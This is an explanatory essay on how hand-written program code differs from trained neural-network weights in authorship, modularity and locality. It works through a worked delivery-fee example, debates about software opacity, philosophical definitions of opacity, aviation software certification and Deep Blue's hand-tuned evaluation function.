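# How program code differs from trained weights: authorship, modularity and locality

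## How code and trained weights are made

A computer program and a neural network can do the same job on the same machine, but people make them in different ways. Programmers write a program as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read and edit. The developers of a neural network write a training procedure, which sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to fit examples. Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. Critics often call them opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their workings well enough to explain or predict what they do. Some answer that large software is opaque too, and others reply that code has three properties that trained weights lack.

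Authorship means that someone put each part of a system there for a reason they could state. Modularity means that the system divides into parts called modules. People can understand, test and replace a module through its interfaces (the stated ways in which one part may affect or use another) without knowing what is inside it. Locality means that a behaviour comes from a small part of the system that people can find and change without affecting the rest.

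The example of a shop's delivery charge shows roughly how program code and trained weights are each made.

### Writing a program

A program starts from a specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do, against which people can judge its behaviour wrong. The shop's specification might read: delivery costs £4, but delivery is free on orders of £50 or more. A programmer works out how a computer could carry that out and writes, here in the language Python:

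```
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 4
```

The first line names the calculation and the one number it needs. The second compares that number with 50, and the remaining lines give the fee in each case. A processor cannot execute this text directly, so another program must translate it into elementary numeric instructions. A compiler does this before the program runs, and an interpreter does it while the program runs. Both preserve the meaning of the text, including any mistakes.

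These lines contain a mistake. ">" means "greater than", so an order of exactly £50 fails the comparison and the customer pays £4. The programmer should have typed ">=", "greater than or equal to". ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, distinguishes three things that everyday speech often treats as one. A person makes an error, the error produces a defect (a bug) in the code, and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs. Here the error was a slip of thought or typing, the bug is the missing "=", and the failure is a £4 charge on a £50 order. If no order ever comes to exactly £50, the bug never causes a failure.

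Such mistakes are common. *Boundary testing*, a chapter from a course on software testing, gives an example similar to the delivery rule, with shipping charged on totals below 100, and notes that programs with a wrong comparison tend to work for most inputs and fail near the boundary. The fault may also start before anyone writes code. Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, warn that people misread phrases like "at least" and "more than" in the specification.

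A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the specification requires. Tests with orders of £20 and £80 both pass despite the bug. Testers therefore pick values at the boundary, such as £49.99 and £50.00, and the second of these exposes the fault. Even that pair would miss some bugs. If the programmer had typed "==", making delivery free only at exactly £50, both tests would pass, and a third test at £50.01 would be needed to find the error. Hamburg and Roman analyse the same problem in a check on the length of a login name, where two boundary tests catch eight of ten possible wrong comparisons and two more tests catch the others.

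Testers can generally try only a finite set of cases from a usually infinite range of inputs, according to *Software Testing*, part of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering. So tests can reveal bugs but generally cannot prove that there are none. The delivery program is a rare exception because it has only 100,001 possible totals, from nothing to £1,000 counted in pence, and a computer could try them all.

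When a test fails, the programmer reproduces the failure, finds the defect and fixes it, in this case by adding one character. The programmer then reruns the test to confirm the repair. Careful teams also rerun their regression tests, which check that what used to work still works.

### Training a network

Some tasks are hard to program this way. Most people recognise a handwritten 9 at once, but *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, explains that a programmer who tries to turn "a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right" into exact instructions soon runs into too many special cases. Developers can instead collect examples labelled with the right answers and fit a neural network to them, without stating the rule. The delivery charge doesn't need a neural network, but it makes the procedure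 easy to follow because anyone can check the answers.

A network consists of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together along with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. (The bias counts as a weight too, since training sets it in the same way.) For the delivery charge, a single neuron with a single input will do:

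output = σ(*w* × *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the order total in pounds, *w* is the weight and *b* is the bias. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The shop treats the output as the probability that delivery is free, and charges £4 when the output is below 0.5. The sum inside the brackets and the output are activations, the numbers a network computes from its weights for a particular input. Activations vary between orders, while *w* and *b* stay fixed after training. Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, where the outputs of one layer are inputs to the next, and the largest have billions of weights.

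Suppose the shop has records of six past orders. Customers paid for delivery on orders of £24, £36 and £46, and got it free on orders of £58, £68 and £80. Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network fits these records. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to what really happened, averaged over all the orders. If delivery was free, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on that order, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

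Training uses a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, rather than a count of wrong answers. According to Neural Networks and Deep Learning, most small changes to the weights leave that count unchanged, so it can't be used to tell which way to move them. The S-shaped curve that determines a neuron's output is smooth too, because a neuron that jumped straight from 0 to 1 could flip its answer after a tiny change in a weight.

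Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. Course notes such as Imperial College London's *Introduction to Deep Learning with PyTorch* give it as a one-line update, which with the letters used here reads:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × gradient

In this line, *w* stands for all the weights, including the bias. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, so that the loss falls. The step size η (eta), also called the learning rate, is a small positive number that the developers choose. If it is too large, the loss may rise, and if it is too small, training takes too long.

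The first step for the delivery neuron can be done by hand. Calculus gives the slopes for a single order. The slope for the bias is the output minus the true outcome (1 for free, 0 for charged), and the slope for the weight is that difference times the order total. If *w* and *b* both start at 0, every output is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. Averaged over the six orders, the slope is −8.33 for the weight and 0 for the bias. With a step size of 0.001, the new weight is 0 − 0.001 × (−8.33), or 0.0083, and the bias stays at 0. The loss drops to 0.65. All six outputs are now above 0.5, which is wrong for the three orders on which customers paid, and the second step pushes the bias below zero.

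After about four million such steps the weight is close to 0.5 and the bias close to −25.9. The network now gets all six past orders right. On new orders near £50 it does less well:

| Order | Fee under the rule | Fee from the code with the bug | Network's sum | Network's output | Fee from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £46 | £4 | £4 | −2.9 | 0.05 | £4 |
| £50 | free | £4 (wrong) | −0.9 | 0.29 | £4 (wrong) |
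| £51 | free | free | −0.4 | 0.40 | £4 (wrong) |
| £52 | free | free | 0.1 | 0.52 | free |
| £58 | free | free | 3.1 | 0.96 | free |

The output reaches 0.5 at an order of £51.80, so customers who spend between £50.00 and £51.79 pay for delivery they should get free. The six records contain nothing between £46 and £58, so any cut-off inside that gap sorts them correctly. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a single cut-off can separate the data perfectly, as it can here, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of such results, treats this as perhaps the simplest case, a network with one neuron. For the shop, the boundary with the widest margin is the midpoint of the gap, £52. Soudry and colleagues also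 showed that gradient descent approaches this boundary very slowly, so the cut-off is still 20 pence short after four million steps.

### The training program and its product

The whole training procedure for the delivery neuron fits in a few lines of Python:

```
from math import exp
past_orders = [(24, 0), (36, 0), (46, 0), (58, 1), (68, 1), (80, 1)]
w, b = 0.0, 0.0
for step in range(4_000_000):
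    slope_w, slope_b = 0.0, 0.0
    for total, free in past_orders:
        output = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w * total + b)))
        slope_w += (output - free) * total / 6
        slope_b += (output - free) / 6
    w = w - 0.001 * slope_w
    b = b - 0.001 * slope_b
```

This is ordinary source code. Someone wrote each line to carry out the update rule, and could test and debug it like the delivery program. A plus sign in place of the minus in the last line would be an ordinary bug. The two numbers the program produces, 0.5 and −25.9, are different from code because nobody typed or chose them. The figure 50 does not appear in them or in the program.

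Larger networks are trained the same way. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes layer by layer, and developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, because going through all of them would take too long. The textbook's program for handwritten digits has 74 lines and produces a network that reads more than 96 per cent of digits correctly. For a language model, people write down the mathematics of the network, the training method and the objective, which is to predict the next token (roughly a word or part of a word). But Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that gradient descent put the details into the network and that "no person did it".

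People disagree about whether to call the result software. The 2024 essay *AI Is Not Software* argues that the code for building a model is software but the model itself is not, because its output depends on a huge set of numbers that no human directly chose. One reader objected that the weights are data, like a photograph, and that a program must still load them and do the arithmetic. The facts are the same under either description. The shop would also need a short program to multiply, add and compare, and another shop with a different threshold could use that program unchanged, because only the two numbers are specific to this shop's rule.

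Developers can also fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the typical size as hundreds or thousands of examples, and describes versions that modify all the existing weights and others that modify only some. Developers make chatbots in a similar way, by training a language model on general text and then on examples of how a chatbot should answer.

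If the shop lowered its free-delivery threshold to £40, a programmer would change the 50 in the source code to 40. To fine-tune the network, the shop would collect some orders placed under the new rule and resume gradient descent from the current weight of 0.5 and bias of −25.9. A single step on one £42 order with free delivery, at the same step size as before, raises the weight to 0.54 and barely moves the bias. The cut-off falls from £51.80 to about £47.80, so orders between those two amounts now get free delivery, but the £42 order is still charged for delivery.

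## The argument that software is opaque too

The delivery program has five lines and the delivery network has two weights, so one person can understand either completely. Nobody understands a whole operating system or telephone network that way. Some people conclude that the opacity of large neural networks is nothing new. They argue that no person or team understands a large software system, yet people use and depend on such systems. On this view, trained networks are larger and harder to follow but otherwise in the same position, so people can live with not understanding them, as they already do with software.

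In the January 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". A letter to the magazine later that year replied that no one person understands existing large computer systems either.

### Patchworks and theories

People complained that software was opaque long before they compared it with AI. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, described two programs that rested on explicit theories, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for applied mathematics. A user who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer was, bugs aside, disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics. Many programs that governments and armies relied on had no such theory behind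 them. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work", and had in mind systems like those that selected targets in Vietnam.

Weizenbaum returned to the subject in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* summarises his view that computers should not make many kinds of decision, especially because large AI programs are "incomprehensible". The slide's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, since someone may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move.

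Weizenbaum's book did not require programmers to understand everything. In a passage quoted on a blog by Natalie, a programmer and his grandchild, he wrote that understanding something "always means understanding it at a certain level". People who give change use arithmetic without knowing the axioms it rests on, and people also write programs to find out what they don't yet understand. Ignorance of the details was normal and mostly harmless, but the patchworks were a more serious problem because they had no theory against which anyone could judge their answers.

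Ronni Rosenberg made most of the first half of today's argument in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT. Rosenberg wrote that so many people work on a large system over so many years that no group can count as its authors or understand it well enough to guarantee its reliability. People depend on the system anyway and accept its output, because checking it would mean redoing the computer's work themselves, which would take too much effort.

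Rosenberg thought that much of society's reliance on poorly understood software was unjustified trust, and that it left nobody responsible for what the systems did. People who make the argument today instead find it reassuring that society has relied on such software for decades.

The thesis also complicates the claim that nobody understands large systems. Rosenberg held that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Users of MACSYMA, a program for solving problems in integral calculus, could understand it even though it was very large, because they could check it against the theory of calculus. They understood what the program as a whole was doing without following the details. But a user who can tell from the theory that an answer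 is wrong may still not know which code to change, and may find that the code itself makes no sense.

### Recent versions of the argument

In February 2026 the software engineer Lorin Hochstein published *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, an essay that compares four views. The oldest is from a 1994 book by the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli. He describes a sociologist who complained at a conference that fewer than 20 per cent of people know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist knew. Someone who can explain the vibrating diaphragm in the handset may not know how the network routes long-distance calls, suppresses echoes or lets rival companies use it at the same time. Hochstein makes the same point about opening a web page. Few people who can describe the messages between a browser and a server can also explain how the laptop encodes them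 for Wi-Fi, or how the transistors in its chip carry out logic.

Three people in the software industry posted the other views on LinkedIn. Simon Wardley warned that building things without understanding the underlying mechanisms is dangerous. Bruce Perens pointed out that developers already do this, with fundamentally wrong mental models of processors and operating systems. Adam Jacob thought AI too useful to give up, even if it takes developers further from the workings of what they build. Hochstein concludes that all four are correct, and that AI will worsen a situation engineers have long been in.

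Bucciarelli and Perens are concerned with how much any one person knows, while Wardley is worried about mechanisms that nobody understands, so all three can be correct. The telephone network is a good example of the first concern but a poor example of the second, because most of its parts have someone whose job is to understand them.

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* led to a sharper exchange. Besides pointing out that no human chose a model's numbers, Manheim argues that ordinary software fails only in ways its instructions determine, and that developers can check each part with tests written in advance and correct the source code when a test fails. A generative model has no specification of what it should and should not do, so developers usually try it on benchmarks meant for humans and expect it to get some things wrong. To change its behaviour, they train it further or reword their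 requests rather than change the original data or training program.

One commenter denied at length that ordinary software has these virtues. Many bugs come from a particular combination of input, code, data and hardware, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory regardless of the code. A failing test may itself be wrong, and many programmers never wrote any tests. Some software is beyond repair. The commenter added that people do test AI models in this way, fixing the random seed and the temperature, two settings that control randomness in the output, so that the same input gives the same answer each time. In the commenter's experience, people who stop thinking of AI as software tend to drift into philosophy when they could be working on faults that might be fixable.

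The comment convincingly corrects Manheim's picture of software, but it does less to show that networks are just harder cases of the same thing. A program without tests lacks them because nobody wrote any, and its developers still could. A network might lack something for a similar reason or a quite different one, and the comment gives no way to tell which. Manheim's replies focused on which category is more useful. He wrote that AI systems fail in different ways from software and that people need a different conceptual model for them.

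Another reader defended reliance on AI systems from an engineer's point of view. No component is certain to work, so engineers measure how often each one fails and add spares and independent checks until the whole system is safe enough. The reader argued that they could treat a trained model the same way. Manheim agreed, but noted that factories already control the variability of human workers this way without anyone calling the workers software.

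Doboszewski and Elder (2026) take a position close to the engineer's in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. This is a better defence of reliance than the fact that people have always relied on software. But it applies equally to programs, networks and telescopes, so it can't show that they are opaque in the same way.

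### Understanding one piece at a time

The usual reply to this argument is that people can understand code in pieces. Probably nobody knows the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but for each piece of it, someone knows that piece or could learn it.

In *Understanding how software works*, the software architect Sebastian Hans (2026) gives two reasons why a programmer can safely build on layers of software and hardware without understanding them all. First, each layer has a specification, which the programmer can rely on most of the time. Second, the translation of code from one layer to the next is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), so the programmer can trace it down through the layers when something goes wrong. Someone who suspects a fault in the Java compiler can read its code, or ask or pay one of its developers for help. Hans admits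 exceptions, such as programs whose parts run at the same time and interfere with each other unpredictably. These are much harder to debug, but programmers can usually understand them in the end.

Wardley says something similar in a comment under *Nobody knows how the whole system works*. An executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of managers and developers who do. The executive has delegated attention, while comprehension stays in the chain or is at least "notionally recoverable". (Wardley's fear is that AI-written code breaks the chain.)

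Another comment there, by Peter Ludemann, describes such a chain. In 1977 Ludemann was on a team building the first all-digital telephone switch. They expected to write the software in neat layers, but a century of older telephone equipment made that impossible. The team borrowed a veteran telephone engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office, described a series of signals between two devices and asked what happened next. George thought about it or looked in a binder, then told them, and they added the answer to code that grew more convoluted every day. The result sounds much like one of Weizenbaum's patchworks, but the special cases had reasons that George could find.

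The person who understood an old system may have retired, and its documentation may have been thrown out. Wardley concedes that many organisations find it hard to recover an understanding of their old systems. Even when people could find something out about a program, they may not have done so. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), gives the example of CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages in cosmology. Cosmologists did not know the code contained errors until Dark Energy Survey scientists ran the same model with both packages and compared the results.

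There is a more serious difficulty with the reply, which is that networks also come in pieces that anyone can understand, since each neuron does only a little arithmetic. If it were enough to understand each piece, no network would be opaque. So the pieces must have jobs that people can describe, and people must be able to work out from those jobs what the whole will do. (The general name for this is compositionality: the behaviour of a whole follows from its parts and the way they are joined.)

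Creel argues that neural networks fall short here. Given the weights and an image, someone could trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and predict how the network would classify the image. They still wouldn't know why it gave that answer, or how much each neuron contributed. A map of a large program's parts and their connections would help, though it may be hard to draw. Creel thinks such a map would not be enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons.

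The number of people involved doesn't explain the difference either. Thousands of programmers may work on an operating system, and unsurprisingly none of them knows all of it. But one student can write a training program, run it and fail to understand the resulting network. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) point out that first courses in machine learning often require students to write their own backpropagation algorithm. They say that there is nothing mysterious about how people train a network, and that the opacity belongs to the trained result.

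### What philosophers mean by opacity

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "opaque" for different conditions. Later philosophers have built on the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing whether its result is right. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

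By the weaker definition, almost all software is opaque to almost everybody, but people can overcome this by studying it. Humphreys applied the stronger definition to ordinary scientific simulations, whose computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He thought this quite different from a large project that scientists divide among themselves so that no one person understands all of it. The stronger kind of opacity therefore existed before large neural networks, which supports the argument that software is opaque too. San Pedro goes further in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* and holds that opacity in general comes in degrees.

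Creel doubts that speed contributes much to software's opacity. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but people can study it afterwards. Complexity is the greater obstacle. Someone could in principle check a long program line by line, but the work might take more than a lifetime, and they might reach the end without understanding how the steps combine to produce the result.

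Creel therefore separates three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. The delivery program's algorithm is to compare the order total with a threshold and charge accordingly. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes a minute's reading for the delivery program. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware. Someone would need it to discover that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit.

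A system can have one of these without the others. Climate models, for instance, are built up piece by piece, and their programmers add kludges, local fixes that make the model work but have no principled justification. Enough kludges can obscure the algorithm even for people who can read every line. Creel regards the structural opacity of a large simulation as accidental, a result of its size and piecemeal growth, because a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. With deep neural networks, people know how the learning procedure works but lack functional transparency about what it has produced.

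Duede and Davey give an example of a computation that is very large but not opaque. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their computer took more than a month to check 1,834 cases, and the proof is too long for any human to check step by step. But Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program did, and could in principle say at any moment which case it was on and how far it had got.

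Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise which cases are four-colourable, and that has never made a mistake. It classifies all 1,834 cases in about a minute. Its users might be able to tell which case it was processing, but not how it was classifying that case. If opacity depended only on how much computation there is to follow, the month-long run should be more opaque than the network.

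Doboszewski and Elder review two further distinctions, which concern neural networks. The philosopher Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. Anders Søgaard separates inference-opacity from training-opacity. A network is inference-opaque if people can't say why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't say why its weights ended up with the values they have.

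The delivery neuron is not opaque in any of these ways, because its cut-off explains every fee it charges and the six past orders explain the cut-off.

Size alone can make a system inference-opaque. A decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions that a computer derives from data, is easy to read with five questions but practically impossible to read with a million. The large tree needn't be training-opaque, because each question may rest on a simple count of examples that anyone could repeat. Gradient descent provides no such count, because each change to a weight depends on the values of all the other weights at the time.

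### Three tests of kind and degree

A difference between code and trained weights is clearly one of kind if code always has some property and trained networks never do, regardless of the system's size or how much effort goes into changing it. It is clearly one of degree if both have the property only in places, lose it as they grow and can regain it with enough work. Most properties probably fall between the two, so it helps to ask separately how consistently code and networks have the property, how size affects it and whether effort can change that.

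One test is whether a property holds for all code and for no trained network. A single exception on either side means the property fails. Intelligibility fails on both sides, because nobody understood the military patchworks and anybody can understand the delivery neuron. The test guards against comparing well-kept code with the most baffling networks, which was roughly the long comment's complaint about Manheim. But it is strict, so a property can fail it and still be common in code and rare in networks.

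To test whether the property survives growth in size, small programs should be compared with small networks, and large programs with large networks. If both lose the property as they grow, size explains the loss, and people who say that networks differ from programs only in being larger are right about that property. If a program can keep it through a month of computation, as Appel and Haken's did, while networks lose it long before they reach the size of a chatbot, something other than size must cause the loss.

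More effort can supply the missing property in some cases but not in others, in line with Humphreys's distinction between what people don't know and what they couldn't know. A team that inherits a neglected program can write the missing tests, rewrite the worst parts or track down whoever remembers why they are there. Researchers who study a trained network often have to discover things that nobody has ever known. That may be slower and more expensive, but biologists routinely do this with organisms that nobody designed. However, no research can uncover a programmer's reason for setting the delivery neuron's bias to −25.9, because no programmer chose that value.

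## Authorship: who decided what each part does

Somebody at the shop chose the 50 in the delivery program, and a new employee can ask that person why. Perhaps the profit on smaller orders doesn't cover the postage. The same person could also confirm that an order of exactly £50 should qualify, which would make the ">" in the code a mistake.

If the person has left, there may still be a record. Most programmers keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores who last changed each line and when, along with a message in which the programmer can give the reason. The message for this line might read "Raise free-delivery threshold from £40 to £50, agreed with finance", although some messages, such as "fix", give no reason. So a line with an author has a reason that people can ask for, a standard for judging whether it is wrong and, sometimes, a recorded history.

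### The programmer's theory

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

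A programmer with the theory of a program can explain what each part of the text corresponds to in the world and why that part is the way it is. When the world changes, the programmer can also see how best to change the program. The shop's programmer knows, for instance, whether "order_total" includes discounts, although the five lines of code don't show this. If the shop starts offering members free delivery, the programmer knows whether that belongs in this calculation or somewhere else.

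In one of the two projects Naur used as evidence, a group of programmers had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group, but several of its main proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. The proposals instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

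The other project was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

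Naur concluded that nobody can write the theory down completely. A program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes apparent when someone requests a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He held that reviving the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to consider discarding the old code and solving the problem afresh.

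These two cases are good evidence that code and documentation can leave out things the code's authors know, although two cases cannot prove anything impossible, and the second group did finish a working compiler. This weakens the contrast with trained networks, because old code may retain much less of its authors' understanding than its tidy text suggests. But a trained network starts out in roughly the condition Naur called death. It runs and gives useful results, and its developers have a theory of the training program, but no team has ever had a theory of what the individual weights are for.

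### A standard the code can fail to meet

An author's reason may be bad, and the code may not do what its author meant. To call either a mistake, people need a standard to judge it against. A specification can serve as that standard. The philosopher and computer scientist Raymond Turner writes that something is a specification "when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*).

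Whether a text is a specification therefore depends on how people use it. Suppose a customer studies the shop's charges and writes down that delivery is free on orders of £50 or more. This is a description, so if the shop then charges £4 for delivery on a £50 order, the customer has to correct the description. If the shop's owner had written the same sentence as a specification, the programmer would have to correct the program instead.

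In *Computational Intention*, Turner describes a program that uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The mathematical definition of that divisor has "normative governance over the program". The definition is the standard both for the program as an abstract text, which someone can try to prove correct for every pair of numbers, and for the physical machine running it, which can only be tested by experiment.

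On this account, a thing can be judged whether or not a person wrote it. The shop can hold its network to the same delivery rule as its program, and the network fails on an order of £50. But the shop can't apply the rule to the network's parts. The comparison in the program's second line has a job of its own, which it does wrongly, whereas the network's bias of −25.9 is neither right nor wrong by itself. The fault could be put down to either the bias or the weight, since the cut-off would be exactly £50 if the weight were 0.518 instead of 0.5, or if the weight stayed at 0.5 and the bias were −25.

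People do revise specifications, as Turner acknowledges, since a specification may turn out to be too expensive to meet or may not capture what the client wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain from someone's intention through the specification, algorithm and source code to machine code and the running machine. At each link, people can judge the lower level by the higher one.

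### Tracing aircraft software to its requirements

In aviation, developers must document much of this chain. American and European regulators accept a joint standard for software on board aircraft, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. It has five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code.

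They must then show how the documents connect. *P10.STM Sample* (2023), a checklist for reviewing this evidence, covers links from high-level to low-level requirements, from low-level requirements to source code, from requirements to test cases, and from test cases to test procedures and results. Each link must be traceable in both directions. NASA's software handbook has a similar rule and illustrates it with a table that people fill in from left to right as the project advances and can later read from right to left. Tracing forwards from a requirement can reveal that nobody implemented it, and tracing backwards from the code can reveal a part that no requirement called for.

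For the shop, the high-level requirement would be the rule as the owner states it. A low-level requirement might be "if the order total is at least 50.00, return 0; otherwise return 4". A reviewer who followed the link from the second line of the code to that requirement would have a good chance of noticing the missing "=".

Tests also help check that each part of the code has a purpose. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, whose company specialises in this certification, explains that low-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour. Developers derive test cases from them and measure how much of the code those tests run, which they call coverage. If some code doesn't run during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and should probably be removed.

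This procedure forces developers to give every part of the code a purpose, at least at the stricter levels. It can't ensure that the requirements are right, and it doesn't preserve everything Naur meant by a theory. A link shows which requirement a line serves, but not why the programmer chose that way of meeting it.

### Where the tracing stops

Aircraft makers would like to use neural networks for jobs that are hard to write explicit rules for, such as recognising obstacles in poor visibility. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why the usual certification evidence is inadequate for these networks. People can't interpret the weights of a deep network, so developers have trouble linking a requirement directly to its implementation. Test coverage is also no longer useful, because every neuron does some arithmetic on every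 input, and a single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage without revealing whether any part of the network lacks a purpose.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE also contrasts software "done by humans for humans" with a machine-developed low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The contrast appears in slides on the committee's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

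The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted in 2021 that its normal methods could not deal with the layers of a design that rely on learning. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers still write requirements for the machine-learned component as a whole, covering its function, safety, performance and operating conditions. Below that level, the evidence concerns the data and the training. Developers must be able to trace the data to its source, check the labels, and show that the examples are complete and representative of the operating conditions. They must also show that the trained model performs well enough on data it has not seen.

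According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA, in its later guidance, expects developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from collecting the raw data to training and installing the model. An investigator could use this record to look for the cause of a fault. Developers can therefore still trace the requirements to the finished component through the data and the training procedure, but not to a particular weight.

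Regulators compensate by keeping networks away from the most dangerous jobs. The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. EASA also will not accept machine-learned components at levels A or B at first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process, and wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that one small level D network complies with FAA rules. The network suggests an efficient cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore.

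The European rules are unfinished. EASA's first formal proposal, published in November 2025, contains what EASA calls "detailed specifications" on the trustworthiness of AI. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026. The committee working on ED-324 had to deal with about 1,800 comments from one ballot and missed its target of June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December.

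### Did Deep Blue's engineers know what every number meant?

Aircraft software has unusually strict rules, so it may not be a fair sample of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader claim about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in the program and every number it generated when it ran. The engineers could have truthfully said, "This number means the following thing, and nothing else". They could also have predicted "with some confidence" how changing a number would change the program's behaviour.

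Most of the numbers in question belonged to the evaluation function, the part that scored a chess position. Deep Blue looked ahead through enormous numbers of possible moves, scored the positions they led to, and picked the move with the best prospects. The score was essentially a weighted sum:

score = *A*₁ × *F*₁ + *A*₂ × *F*₂ + *A*₃ × *F*₃ + …

Each *F* is a feature of the position, and each *A* is the weight of the corresponding feature. For example, if *F*₁ is the number of white pawns minus the number of black pawns, then *A*₁ is the value of a pawn.

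*Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes how they built this function. The machine's chess chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, or features, from a particular piece on a particular square to much more complicated arrangements. The team had redesigned the function for the 1997 match, raising the number of features from about 6,400 to about 8,000. It added some of them because of particular problems it had noticed in Deep Blue's 1996 games against Kasparov, or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team created and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, and for some of the numbers an engineer could even have named the game that prompted them.

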